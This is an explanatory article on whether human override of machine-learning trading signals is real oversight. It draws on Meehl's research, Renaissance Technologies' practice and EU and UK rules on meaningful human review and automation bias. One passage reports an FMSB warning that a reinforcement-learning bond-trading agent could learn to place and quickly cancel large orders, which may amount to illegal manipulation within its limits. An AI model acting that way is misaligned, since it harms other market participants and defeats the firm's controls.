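# Human override of machine-learning trading signals: is oversight real when traders rarely deviate from the model?

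## How traders use machine-learning signals and what counts as an override

A machine-learning trading signal is a proposed trade or price prediction from a statistical model trained on past market data. Banks, hedge funds, asset managers and proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) use these signals to decide what to buy or sell, how much and when. At many of these firms, a trader or portfolio manager can reject or change what the model proposes, and doing so is called human override. People inside and outside the industry disagree about the value of this power when traders and portfolio managers hardly ever use it.

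### From data to order

Suppose a fund runs a model that forecasts the weekly returns of several hundred shares. The steps in this invented example are ordinary. Over the weekend, the fund's computers collect prices, trading volumes, company accounts and news. Software turns this data into features, which are numerical descriptions of the market, such as a share's price change over the past month. The model uses these features to forecast that shares in one company, XYZ, will rise by 2% in the coming week. A second program compares the forecast with the fund's holdings and risk limits and proposes buying 40,000 shares. The forecast and the proposal are both signals because nobody has sent an order yet, but a person can refuse the proposal more easily.

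On Monday morning a portfolio manager sees the proposal in a list of sixty on a screen and accepts it. A trader or an execution algorithm then splits the purchase into small orders to avoid pushing the price up. Each order passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on price, size and volume, before it reaches the exchange.

Faster desks follow the same sequence with fewer pauses. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, investigated several high-frequency trading firms in 2022, and its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* gives the example of a program with one instruction: if the price will be higher one second from now, send a buy order. In an older version, experienced traders choose the test for whether the price will be higher, for instance that it has risen by more than 1% in the past ten seconds. In the newer version, a logistic regression, a standard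 method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, makes the prediction from a thousand features. The rest of the program is unchanged. The machine-learning model only supplies a prediction to the trading algorithm, and in the firms the AFM examined, programmers had fixed in advance what the algorithm could do next: send, amend or cancel an order. A human can intervene between the prediction and the action if there is time.

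Reinforcement learning closes much of that gap. A model learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward, then outputs that action without a separate forecast for a human to inspect. The AFM found no firm in its 2022 sample using it for trading. By February 2026, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for wholesale markets, had included it in a worked example in *AI in Trading* (2026). The example describes a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to its clients. Language models first turn news and central-bank texts into measures of market sentiment. Other models then forecast prices and estimate risk and trading costs. Execution and pricing algorithms, some of which use reinforcement learning, decide how to trade and adjust the quotes, and automatic controls check position, size and price before any trade goes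 through. Nobody approves individual quotes, but the FMSB still assigns oversight and intervention to human traders, who supervise the system from outside it.

### What counts as an override

An override is a human decision to refuse, resize, delay or reverse what the signal proposes, or to switch the model off. Given the signal to buy 40,000 shares of XYZ, a portfolio manager could refuse and buy none, buy only 10,000 because the company is facing a lawsuit that the model has no data on, wait until Thursday's earnings announcement is out, or sell XYZ instead. Switching the model off cancels every signal it would have produced for that share, that strategy or the whole desk until somebody turns it back on, so a firm that logs it as a single override will understate its effect.

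If the signal leaves the timing open, a trader who spreads the purchase over the day is executing the signal rather than delaying it. Retraining the model is not an override either, because it changes next week's signals without departing from any of this week's. A team can therefore rework its model every month and truthfully report no overrides. A manager who sells the XYZ shares on Wednesday, while the model still proposes to hold them, does override the model, even though the refusal comes later than usual.

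Traders also talk of "overriding" a limit, which is different from overriding a signal. Suppose the XYZ order is larger than the desk's usual maximum and triggers a soft block, a warning that the trader can dismiss, unlike a hard block, which the trader cannot lift. If the trader dismisses the warning and the order goes out, the trader has overridden a control but followed the signal, because the order carries out the model's proposal in full. In the systems that the FMSB describes, the controls are independent of the AI models, so a trader can disagree with one and agree with the other. A firm that records both acts as "overrides" could mistake a desk that dismisses the warning on every oversized order for a desk that often rejects its model's signals. An order stopped by a hard block is not an override either, because no human decided anything about the signal.

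### Three ways to place the human

Firms give the human one of three positions. The most demanding requires a person to approve each trade before it reaches the market. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, gives the example of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, whose dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade. However, one approval can cover many trades. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, mentions traders who must authorise "single or multiple orders" before submission, so a single click could approve sixty trades.

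Under the second arrangement, the model's orders go out unless someone stops them. The trader monitors positions, profits and alerts on a screen, and can cancel orders or halt the model. Under the third, the human only sets limits beforehand on position size, order size and losses, and the model trades freely within them. The FMSB gives a similar case as an illustration, in which reinforcement-learning agents make markets in corporate bonds and adjust their own quotes, order sizes and spreads (the gap between buying and selling price) with limited human input. It reports that fully autonomous systems are not yet in use in wholesale markets.

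The arrangements differ in what happens when the trader does nothing. If a person must approve each trade, an ignored trade is not executed, but if a person may only intervene, it goes through. In the second case, the records look the same whether the trader checked every order and found no fault or checked none. When a person only sets limits, they don't review individual signals, so there is almost nothing they can override except by changing the limits or switching the system off.

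ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer has determined the timing, price or quantity of an order, or whether to place it at all, even if a trader then approves it. EU law defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention", and ESMA expects some firms to argue that a trader's sign-off takes them outside the definition, an argument it rejects. A tool that only draws a trader's attention to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. Both kinds of desk may have a person reading a model's suggestions on a screen, but only a desk engaged in algorithmic trading has to meet the rules on testing and controlling algorithms.

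### Why the holding period matters

Which of these arrangements a firm can use depends heavily on the holding period, the time between opening a position and closing it. A weekly forecast loses little value if a portfolio manager spends ten minutes checking it, but a forecast for the next second is worthless by the time anyone has read it. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to even a simple prompt, and in that time a model that updates its quote every millisecond will have replaced it about 250 times.

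The models that the AFM examined in 2022 belong at the fast end. They used the state of the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell), and recent data generally predicted better than older data. Typical features included the imbalance between buyers and sellers over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. No trader could review such a signal before it expired, and hundreds or thousands of overlapping features would make it hard to judge even with unlimited time. Human override at this speed means withdrawing quotes, tightening a limit or shutting the model down.

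A long holding period makes review possible but does not guarantee it, because the number of signals also matters. At four minutes each, one person can review the sixty proposals on the Monday list in four hours. Four hundred proposals would take more than three working days, and most of the week that the model was forecasting would be over. A manager with that many proposals will look properly at a few large or odd trades and approve the rest. The argument over rare overrides is therefore mainly about slower desks, which trade over hours, days or weeks, because a person there could have rejected a trade.

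### How many firms use such models

*AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (AFM, 2026) gives the broadest recent count. It surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025 and found that 170 (53%) used AI or planned to within twelve months. It counts proprietary traders, trading venues and custodians as asset managers. The 53% figure is a poor guide to how many desks have a trading model, because 94% of the 170 firms used general-purpose models, only 18% had tailored models of their own, and the most frequent use was gathering information for analysis. Proprietary traders are the exception, as 26 of 36 firms (72%) used AI or planned to, and 62% of those 26 used it to predict prices.

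An earlier AFM study, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* (2023), reported that at four major Dutch firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as shares and futures relied on machine learning. The finding is now dated, and the AFM called it a snapshot. It also describes very fast traders, who could never review individual signals.

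Evidence on slower investors comes from the investment consultancy Mercer, which surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in early 2026. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, but only 5% allowed it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) adds, from the same survey, that signal generation is among the most common current uses, while far fewer managers use AI in portfolio construction or trade execution. So at these firms a model usually suggests and a person decides, at least on paper. Mercer's 2024 survey came closest to counting this arrangement directly. InvestorDaily reported that 20% of the surveyed teams that had integrated AI said it proposed decisions that human managers could override.

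*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that funds describing themselves as AI-driven held about 1.2% to 1.4% of hedge fund assets in 2022 to 2024, up from 0.3% to 0.6% in 2014 to 2020. The researchers counted a fund only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques, so the true share is probably higher. These figures don't measure how often anyone overrides a model.

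### Ninety-seven signals out of a hundred

If a desk receives 100 signals and carries out 97 exactly as the model proposed, its follow-through rate (the share of signals carried out as proposed) is 97% and its override rate is 3%. These rates alone do not show what the human is doing.

A trader who overrides three of 100 signals may have examined all 100 and found good reason to object to three. The count would be the same if the trader approved whatever appeared on the screen and made three exceptions one morning because a colleague mentioned some news. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, would produce a high follow-through rate for a bad reason. Psychologists also describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where it outperforms one's own judgement. A trader who has learned to resist that tendency would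 also have a high follow-through rate, but for a good reason.

Critics of desks where traders rarely deviate from the model suspect that oversight there is nominal, meaning that a human may intervene but in practice does not change outcomes when the model is wrong. Oversight fails when traders let a bad signal through, not when they leave sound signals alone, however often they do so.

Regulators rely on humans to oversee trading models, so it matters to them whether that oversight is real. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from April 2026, calls continuing human oversight essential for checking that trading models behave as intended, and holds the firm responsible for its trading however opaque the model becomes.

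## The view that rare overrides are good practice

Some managers of systematic funds, which trade by tested rules, would be pleased to see a trader follow 97 signals out of 100. In their view, the firm does its thinking when it builds and tests the model, and a trader who reconsiders every trade will usually make the results worse. They believe traders should step in only when something has plainly happened that the model cannot take into account, and that most of the oversight belongs with the people who test the model, set its limits and check its results.

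### Formulas and expert judgement

The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with fixed formulas as ways to make forecasts from facts about a person. About 20 studies had tested both by then. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and a later critic showed that the exception was a tie.

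Some of the formulas were crude. In a study published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 equally weighted factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

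*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were close to a tie. A clear win meant a lead about as large as a 60% hit rate has over a 50% one. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. Long experience made little or no difference to how well they did against it.

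When a portfolio manager and a model disagree about whether to buy a security, the desk cannot follow both, so it matters which of them is right more often in such cases. A manager might object that a good desk uses both the model and the manager's judgement. Clinicians made the same argument to Grove and Meehl, who replied that the two methods often disagree and that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. Managers who think they are an exception to the research need a track record to prove it.

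These studies apply only partly to trading. They covered health and human behaviour, and their closest task to finance was predicting which firms would go bankrupt. They also compared experts working alone with formulas working alone, whereas a trader with a veto can accept most signals and step in only when confident. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the experts could skip hard cases while the formula had to predict them all, because skipping would have given the experts an unfair advantage. Their count is therefore good evidence against replacing a sound model with a trader's judgement, but weaker evidence against letting a trader refuse three signals in a hundred.

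### The broken leg

Meehl himself accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would overrule the equation. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that its data would include few or none, but anyone can see that a person who has just broken a leg will probably stay home.

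In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl looked at the few studies in which experts saw the formula's answer and could change it. They concluded that the experts would have done better to leave it alone, because they found too many exceptions and made more bad corrections than good ones. They suggested that experts who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage over the formula, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

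A trader could make the same mistake. Suppose XYZ agrees on Sunday night to a takeover at a fixed cash price, after the fund's computers have collected their data. The share price will now stay close to the offer whatever the model forecast, so this is a broken leg. The lawsuit against XYZ is a harder case, because other investors have also read about it and may already have pushed the price down. A feeling that the market is nervous is not a broken leg. Every company has something unusual going on in any given week, so a manager who looks for a reason to refuse a trade will find one.

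Experience may not correct this, because trading signals are only slightly better than chance. Fin24's *Meet the scientists who makes the world's most money* (2016) repeats an example from Peter Brown, who now runs the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies: the French market was less likely to rise when Paris was cloudy, but the pattern held only slightly more than half the time. If a signal is right 52 times in 100, a trader who refuses it at random will see the refused trade lose money 48% of the time, and each of those refusals will look like good judgement. Teitelbaum's *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (2007) reports that Renaissance's founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, compared his method to growing wheat over thousands of acres. Some stalks do badly, but the farmer earns a living from the whole crop.

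Suppose that three of 100 signals are broken legs that would lose $10,000 each, and that the other 97 earn an average of $2,000 each. A trader who stops two of the three saves $20,000, but ten needless refusals would forgo the same amount. If each broken leg would lose $100,000 instead, the trader could refuse all 97 other signals and still come out $6,000 ahead. The case for rare overrides therefore depends on something else keeping the worst losses small.

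### Funds that restrict overrides

Renaissance is the best-known example of a firm that discourages overrides. Simons started out trading on judgement, which models replaced over time. In an interview transcribed by Alpha Architect (2015), he recalled two very successful years without any models, which he attributed to luck. He called the work "gut-wrenching" because he could feel like a genius one morning and a fool the next.

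One of the firm's current principles is "no interference", Brown said in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). He explained that the staff know how to build large mathematical models but have no special insight into markets, so they leave the trading systems alone. They do cut positions when they think the model underestimates the risk from something happening in the world, but Brown called such occasions "pretty rare". To make such a cut, a manager needs only a reason to think the model's forecast is less certain than usual, not a better forecast.

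Simons went further, saying that the key to his success was that he "never overrode the model", according to a New Yorker profile quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*. This is hard to reconcile with August 2007, when many quantitative funds suddenly lost money at the same time. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, probably because they had to, which pushed prices against everyone with similar positions. Renaissance's Medallion fund lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days.

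Brown has described the argument inside the firm. Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions hard, as did the head of risk control, and Brown's colleague Robert Mercer did not object. The model was making the largest predictions Brown had ever seen, and he concluded that other funds were dumping similar holdings at absurd prices. He argued for keeping the positions or even adding to them. He lost the vote three to one but persuaded the others to sell more slowly. Prices then recovered. Medallion ended August up 3.9%, according to Teitelbaum, and gained 85.9% for the whole year, according to Fin24.

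Fin24 also says the executives were on the verge of selling when the market turned, and that they learned not to "mess with the models". Brown, who was in the room, says they did sell, and Greg Zuckerman's book about Simons gives the same account, as summarised in Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019). Some people complained afterwards that the gains would have been larger if Simons had not overridden the system. Simons replied that he would make the same decision again.

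The recovery makes the complaint plausible, but it doesn't prove Simons wrong. He did not know whether the firm could survive further losses, and a fund that has collapsed earns nothing when prices recover. Brown concluded that the firm should keep enough money in reserve to hold on through the next such week. With a reserve, a firm decides in advance how much loss it can stand instead of deciding in a panic.

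Brown's other stories support different conclusions. In early 2000, the head of risk control warned him that Renaissance held too much in technology shares. Brown told him not to worry, because "the computer knew what it was doing". The fund then took large losses three days in a row, and Brown offered to resign for failing to appreciate the risk. This looks like automation bias in a senior expert, at a firm that prided itself on leaving the model alone. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market plunged and recovered within about half an hour, Renaissance's staff noticed absurd prices and long delays in the price feeds, and stopped trading until conditions returned to normal. That was close to a true broken leg, since anyone watching could tell that the data going into the model was wrong.

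More recent results illustrate why these firms fear improvised selling. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance quant funds see steep losses amid tariff turmoil* reported that Renaissance's institutional equities fund was the hardest hit of the firm's funds in April 2025. By early July, according to The Star's *Quant funds reap gains amid volatile market* (2025), the same fund was up about 11% for the year. A manager who had sold in April and stayed out would have missed the recovery. These returns don't show whether anyone at Renaissance cut positions that month, so the recovery can't be credited to non-interference.

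Renaissance is also an unusual firm to learn from, because it has been extraordinarily profitable and the people describing its methods became rich from them. People are less likely to write about the principles of a fund that trusted its model just as firmly and went bankrupt.

### Why an override spoils the test

Systematic managers have another objection to overrides, which would apply even to a trader with good judgement. Simons told Alpha Architect's interviewer that somebody guesses that a pattern might predict prices, tests it on long historical data, and adds it to the system only if it works. The firm then has some evidence of how the strategy behaves in good and bad years. If a trader refuses some of the signals, the firm is trading a different strategy, and it has no such evidence for that one because nobody can find out which trades the trader would have refused in, say, 2008.

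Traders are also unlikely to refuse signals at random. They are most tempted to intervene after heavy losses. Brown's colleagues sold after such losses in 2007, when the model was predicting its largest gains. A strategy that earns much of its profit in a few frightening weeks could do very well in a test but poorly in practice if the trader doesn't follow it during those weeks.

Refusing one trade can also upset others that the trader meant to leave alone. Suppose the model proposes buying XYZ and selling short a competitor's shares, which is a bet that they will fall. The two trades together make money if XYZ does better than its competitor, even if the whole industry falls. A trader who refuses to buy XYZ but lets the short sale through now has a bet against the competitor alone, which the model never proposed. Simons said that the hardest mathematics at Renaissance went into keeping down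 the volatility of the whole portfolio, and a trader looking at one line on a screen can't see that calculation.

When Brown joined Renaissance in 1993, its share-trading system made money in simulation but consistently lost it in live trading. His colleagues planned to ensure that the simulator and the live system matched by reading the code carefully. Brown thought this was hopeless, and he and Mercer rewrote the whole system. Software caused that mismatch, but frequent overrides would also make live trading differ from the tested system, and the firm would struggle to tell whether the model or the trader was to blame for a bad year.

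One weakness of this argument is that past tests go out of date. Simons told Teitelbaum that the laws of markets, unlike those of physics, tend to change over time. In a new kind of market, the model is untested too. Systematic managers would answer that the firm should then change the model and test the new version. They can also use past data to test an emergency rule, such as halving every position after a 5% loss in a week. But research takes time, and on a morning like those of August 2007, somebody has to decide what to do before it is finished.

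### Where the oversight goes instead

If traders leave most signals alone, other people have to do most of the oversight. *The Disappearing Edge*, a 2025 article in the Financial Analysts Journal, describes the portfolio manager's new role as an "allocator and model steward" who decides how much money each model gets, looks after the models, and no longer makes every decision alone.

The FMSB's February 2026 review gives the fullest account of how this could work. The FMSB expects firms to run into practical limits when they try to explain the inner workings of complex models, and recommends paying more attention to the models' outputs. A desk may never learn why a model forecast a 2% rise in XYZ over a week, but it can check a week later whether the rise happened. The FMSB also wants firms to confirm that a model gives the same output under the same conditions, and to keep measuring its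 accuracy once it is in use.

Checking forecasts afterwards won't stop a bad order, so the FMSB also relies on limits outside the AI layer that apply whatever the model proposes. Some harmful behaviour would stay within all of these limits. The review warns that one of its bond-trading agents could learn to get better trades by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which could amount to illegal manipulation. Each order might be within its limits, so the firm also needs monitoring for suspicious patterns across many orders.

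Finally, the FMSB wants named people to answer for each model. In its market-making example, one person owns the code and another owns the program's business use and risks. Both need alerts, performance figures and a way to intervene. The FMSB does not tell traders to override less, but defenders of rare overrides can still draw on its account because it describes many duties besides second-guessing each signal.

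One of the review's case studies should also worry those defenders. Whenever a client asks for a price, an AI tool searches the bank's emails, call records and past trades and gives the sales trader a short summary, for instance that the client has been trading less and should get a worse price. The FMSB accepts that the trader may come to rely on these summaries "without applying appropriate judgment or commercial awareness", though it adds that traders can rely too heavily on other aids as well. It proposes employing staff who understand the tool's purpose and limitations, but offers no evidence that such staff avoid this. Its account comes from discussions with its own members, who have an interest in finding their existing controls adequate. Limits on price or size would help little, because a price can be unfair to one client and still be normal for the market.

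Defenders of rare overrides therefore have to show that traders' overrides usually cost money, and that limits and monitoring catch the bad signals traders let through. The first claim requires comparing what each desk earned with what it would have earned by following every signal. As for the second, an order for 40,000 shares of XYZ at the market price may pass every check on price and size even if the model proposed it because of a misplaced decimal point in the company's accounts.

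## The view that a trader who rarely deviates is a formality

Suppose the portfolio manager approves all sixty trades on Monday's list, including the XYZ order with the misplaced decimal point. The fund would make the same trades if a program clicked "approve" every Monday instead. Critics of such desks conclude that the model makes the decisions and the human's approval is a formality.

### The same trades without the trader

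The argument depends on the idea that a person controls a decision only if that person could change it. If a desk follows 97 of every 100 signals, its trades would be almost the same without a trader. Overriding the other three on a whim changes the portfolio a little, but a bad order can still go through.

The argument is weakest where it infers what the manager would have done from what the manager did. If none of the year's signals was plainly wrong, the records can't show whether the manager would have stopped one that was. Critics have a stronger case when they look at the manager's circumstances, which they can do before any bad order arrives. A manager who has two minutes for sixty trades, can't see why the model proposed them, and has to justify every refusal but never an approval is unlikely to stop a bad order.

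Some firms would agree that the trader is a formality. Renaissance follows a principle of "no interference", so it doesn't need to claim that a trader judges each trade on its merits. The criticism matters more for a firm that tells its clients or its regulator that a person checks every trade, and relies on that person to catch what its automatic limits miss.

### Who set the terms of the order

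In its briefing of 26 February 2026, ESMA rejected the argument that a trader's sign-off takes a firm outside the definition of algorithmic trading. It reasoned that an approval doesn't change the fact that a computer set one of the order's parameters, such as its price or quantity. This comes close to the critics' position, but ESMA was addressing the narrower question of which firms must follow the algorithmic trading rules in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues.

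A more detailed rule defining "limited or no human intervention" supports this reading. Under the UK version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage between initiating an order and executing it. This holds even if a person makes the decisions at another stage. ESMA adds that MiFID II's exclusion for simple order processing covers human intervention only where it extends to all the trading parameters.

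Suppose an investment firm covered by these rules runs the XYZ model, and its software proposes buying 40,000 shares at a certain price and time. If the manager approves the order, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading. If the manager cuts it to 10,000 shares, the trade is still algorithmic because the software chose the price and the time. Even if the manager resized every order, for an override rate of 100%, the desk would still meet the definition of algorithmic trading.

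Now suppose the software only reports that XYZ looks cheap, and the manager sets every term of the order and places it by hand. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) introduced an exemption for tools that only inform a trader, so this isn't algorithmic trading, even if the manager acts on every tip. ESMA's test therefore depends on who set the parameters, not on how often the human disagreed.

Paragraph 11 of the 2026 briefing makes the boundary less clear. In it, ESMA lists signal-based trading and machine-learning strategies among the activities that can amount to determining parameters. They can count even when they take no direct part in execution, if they "influence algorithmic trade decision-making and parameter determination". A forecast on a screen influences the trade that a manager makes after reading it, so a broad reading of paragraph 11 would cover the tools that paragraph 9 leaves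 out.

The two paragraphs are consistent if the word "algorithmic" limits the first one. A signal would then count when it feeds another program that sets a parameter, but not when only a person reads it. This is a sensible reading, though ESMA doesn't spell it out, and some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, a manager might type "40,000" into a separate order form because the screen suggested buying that many shares. ESMA's reasoning about approvals suggests that this is still algorithmic trading, since otherwise a firm could avoid the rules by making its traders retype everything.

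Many desks will fall within the definition simply because they use an algorithm to execute orders. Even if the manager chooses everything about the XYZ order, handing it to an algorithm that splits it into smaller pieces makes the execution algorithmic, and the exemption for tools that only inform no longer applies. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that the definition could catch seemingly basic automated processing, even where a person must authorise the order.

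ESMA's position means that a signature does not turn a computer's order into a human's, which supports only part of the critics' case. ESMA also notes that many firms use human intervention to control their trading and its risks, and it doesn't tell them to stop. It does not want them to use the signature to avoid the testing, automatic controls and yearly self-assessment that the rules require.

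### When a human review counts

Lawyers have examined rubber-stamping most closely in data protection, where a person's loan or job may depend on software. The rules don't apply to an order for XYZ shares, because it isn't a decision about a person. But they address a similar problem, in which an organisation puts someone at the end of an automated process and then says that this person made the decision.

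Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, so employing a person to click on each result does not avoid the restriction.

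The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies the same standard. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* requires reviewers to take an active part that is more than a "token gesture". They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, which they should weigh together with other factors. The ICO adds that if reviewers can use only the data that the system used, their review may not be meaningful enough. This applies well to trading, since a manager who sees only the model's inputs won't learn about Sunday night's takeover of XYZ, and stopping trades in such cases is the main reason to have a manager there.

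The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the critics' argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

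The Court took account of how often the bank followed the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's remark that a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, Article 22 could be circumvented, leaving a gap in people's legal protection. A critic could compare the trading model to SCHUFA and the trader to the bank, although the Court was protecting loan applicants and the XYZ order has no applicant. The ruling also doesn't set a rate of agreement above which a human decision counts as automated.

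The UK has written the standard into law. Under *Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. Organisations may now take most solely automated decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

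The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A trader who approves every signal without reading it would pass that test because they could have refused, but would probably fail the general test, which requires meaningful involvement. Critics of trading desks are in effect asking for the general test, and a firm that points to the reject button on the trader's screen is relying on the weaker one.

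In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while it can still change, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, so occasional spot-checks aren't enough. Designing or building the system doesn't count as review either, because that work happens before anyone applies the system to a particular person.

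This last point conflicts with the view of systematic managers, who believe that most of the oversight belongs in building and testing the model. However, the ICO's reason for it applies poorly to a fund. A wrongly rejected loan applicant gains nothing from the system treating most other people correctly, whereas a fund investor owns a share of the whole portfolio and can reasonably accept many bad trades if the total does well. The case for reviewing every decision is therefore weaker in trading, except for the rare order that could do serious damage on its own.

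Still, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how easily an organisation can misjudge its own reviews. The regulator looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of them believed that the scores only supported a human decision, since hiring managers looked at a dashboard and chose the candidates themselves. But the ICO found evidence that many managers were unlikely to look at the responses of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the applications the software marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them, despite having been trained to review them all.

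The ICO concluded that the rejections in its case study were solely automated, even though the same manager properly reviewed other candidates. A portfolio manager who studies the five largest trades on the Monday list and approves the other fifty-five at once does much the same. This may be sensible, but careful review of five trades doesn't entitle the firm to describe all sixty as human decisions.

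### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The person must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, particularly when it makes recommendations for a human to decide on. A portfolio manager reviewing a list of trading signals is in that position.

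Article 14 nevertheless doesn't apply to trading systems. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, but ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading currently is not. The list is reviewed every year, so this could change. The EU also changed the timetable for the high-risk duties in 2026, when most of them were originally due to begin, but this doesn't affect systems the duties don't cover. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency rules, but those don't require anyone to review its trades.

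Even if the EU added trading to the list, Article 14 would not settle the dispute, because it is mostly about what the overseer is able to do. A firm could train its traders to recognise automation bias, give each of them a stop button, and then find that nobody had pressed it in three years. It would still have to work out whether the traders had been careful or inattentive.

### An impossible job

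The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, doubts that putting a person in charge achieves much by itself. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common assumptions about oversight and gives examples of each one failing. Between 2014 and 2019, for instance, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

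Incentives can stop people from overriding a system, just as a ban can. The EDPS also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used income records to send debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without a proper review. Traders can face a milder version of this pressure. A trader who refuses a signal that would have made $50,000 is held responsible for the missed profit, but one who follows a signal that loses $50,000 can put part of the blame on the model. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear it will prove to have been right.

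Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating alone and design the oversight accordingly. For a trading desk, this would mean setting limits on position size and losses as though no trader would ever refuse a signal. Any bad signals that traders did stop would be extra protection. This is probably the most useful of the critics' proposals for trading, because a firm could adopt it without accusing anyone of carelessness or first establishing whether its traders are paying attention.

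The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Defenders of rare overrides use the same fact to argue that a trader who can't forecast better than the model should leave it alone, while critics argue that such a trader can't supervise its forecasts either.

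This view is too pessimistic about some errors. Ordinary bad signals are close to impossible to catch, since a manager can't tell whether a forecast of a 2% rise should have been 1%, however carefully they look. But anyone who looks at a company's reported profit can notice that it has increased a hundredfold since last quarter, even with no skill at forecasting. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people will always catch even such gross errors.

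Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks a weak human check can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies also give officials a reason to feel safe using faulty algorithms. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

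The same thing could happen at a trading firm. A risk committee that has doubts about a new model might approve it anyway because "a trader can always say no". If the trader almost never does, the committee has accepted the risk with very little protection. Trading firms do have a stronger reason than the government agencies Green discusses to find out whether the check works, because a bad model loses their own or their clients' money, often quickly. They have less reason to worry about losses that fall on other people in the market.

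A weak check can also harm the person who performs it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, she argues, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots immediately had to handle a confusing emergency. The EDPS quotes Elish's remark that taking over at the last minute is "something humans do not do well".

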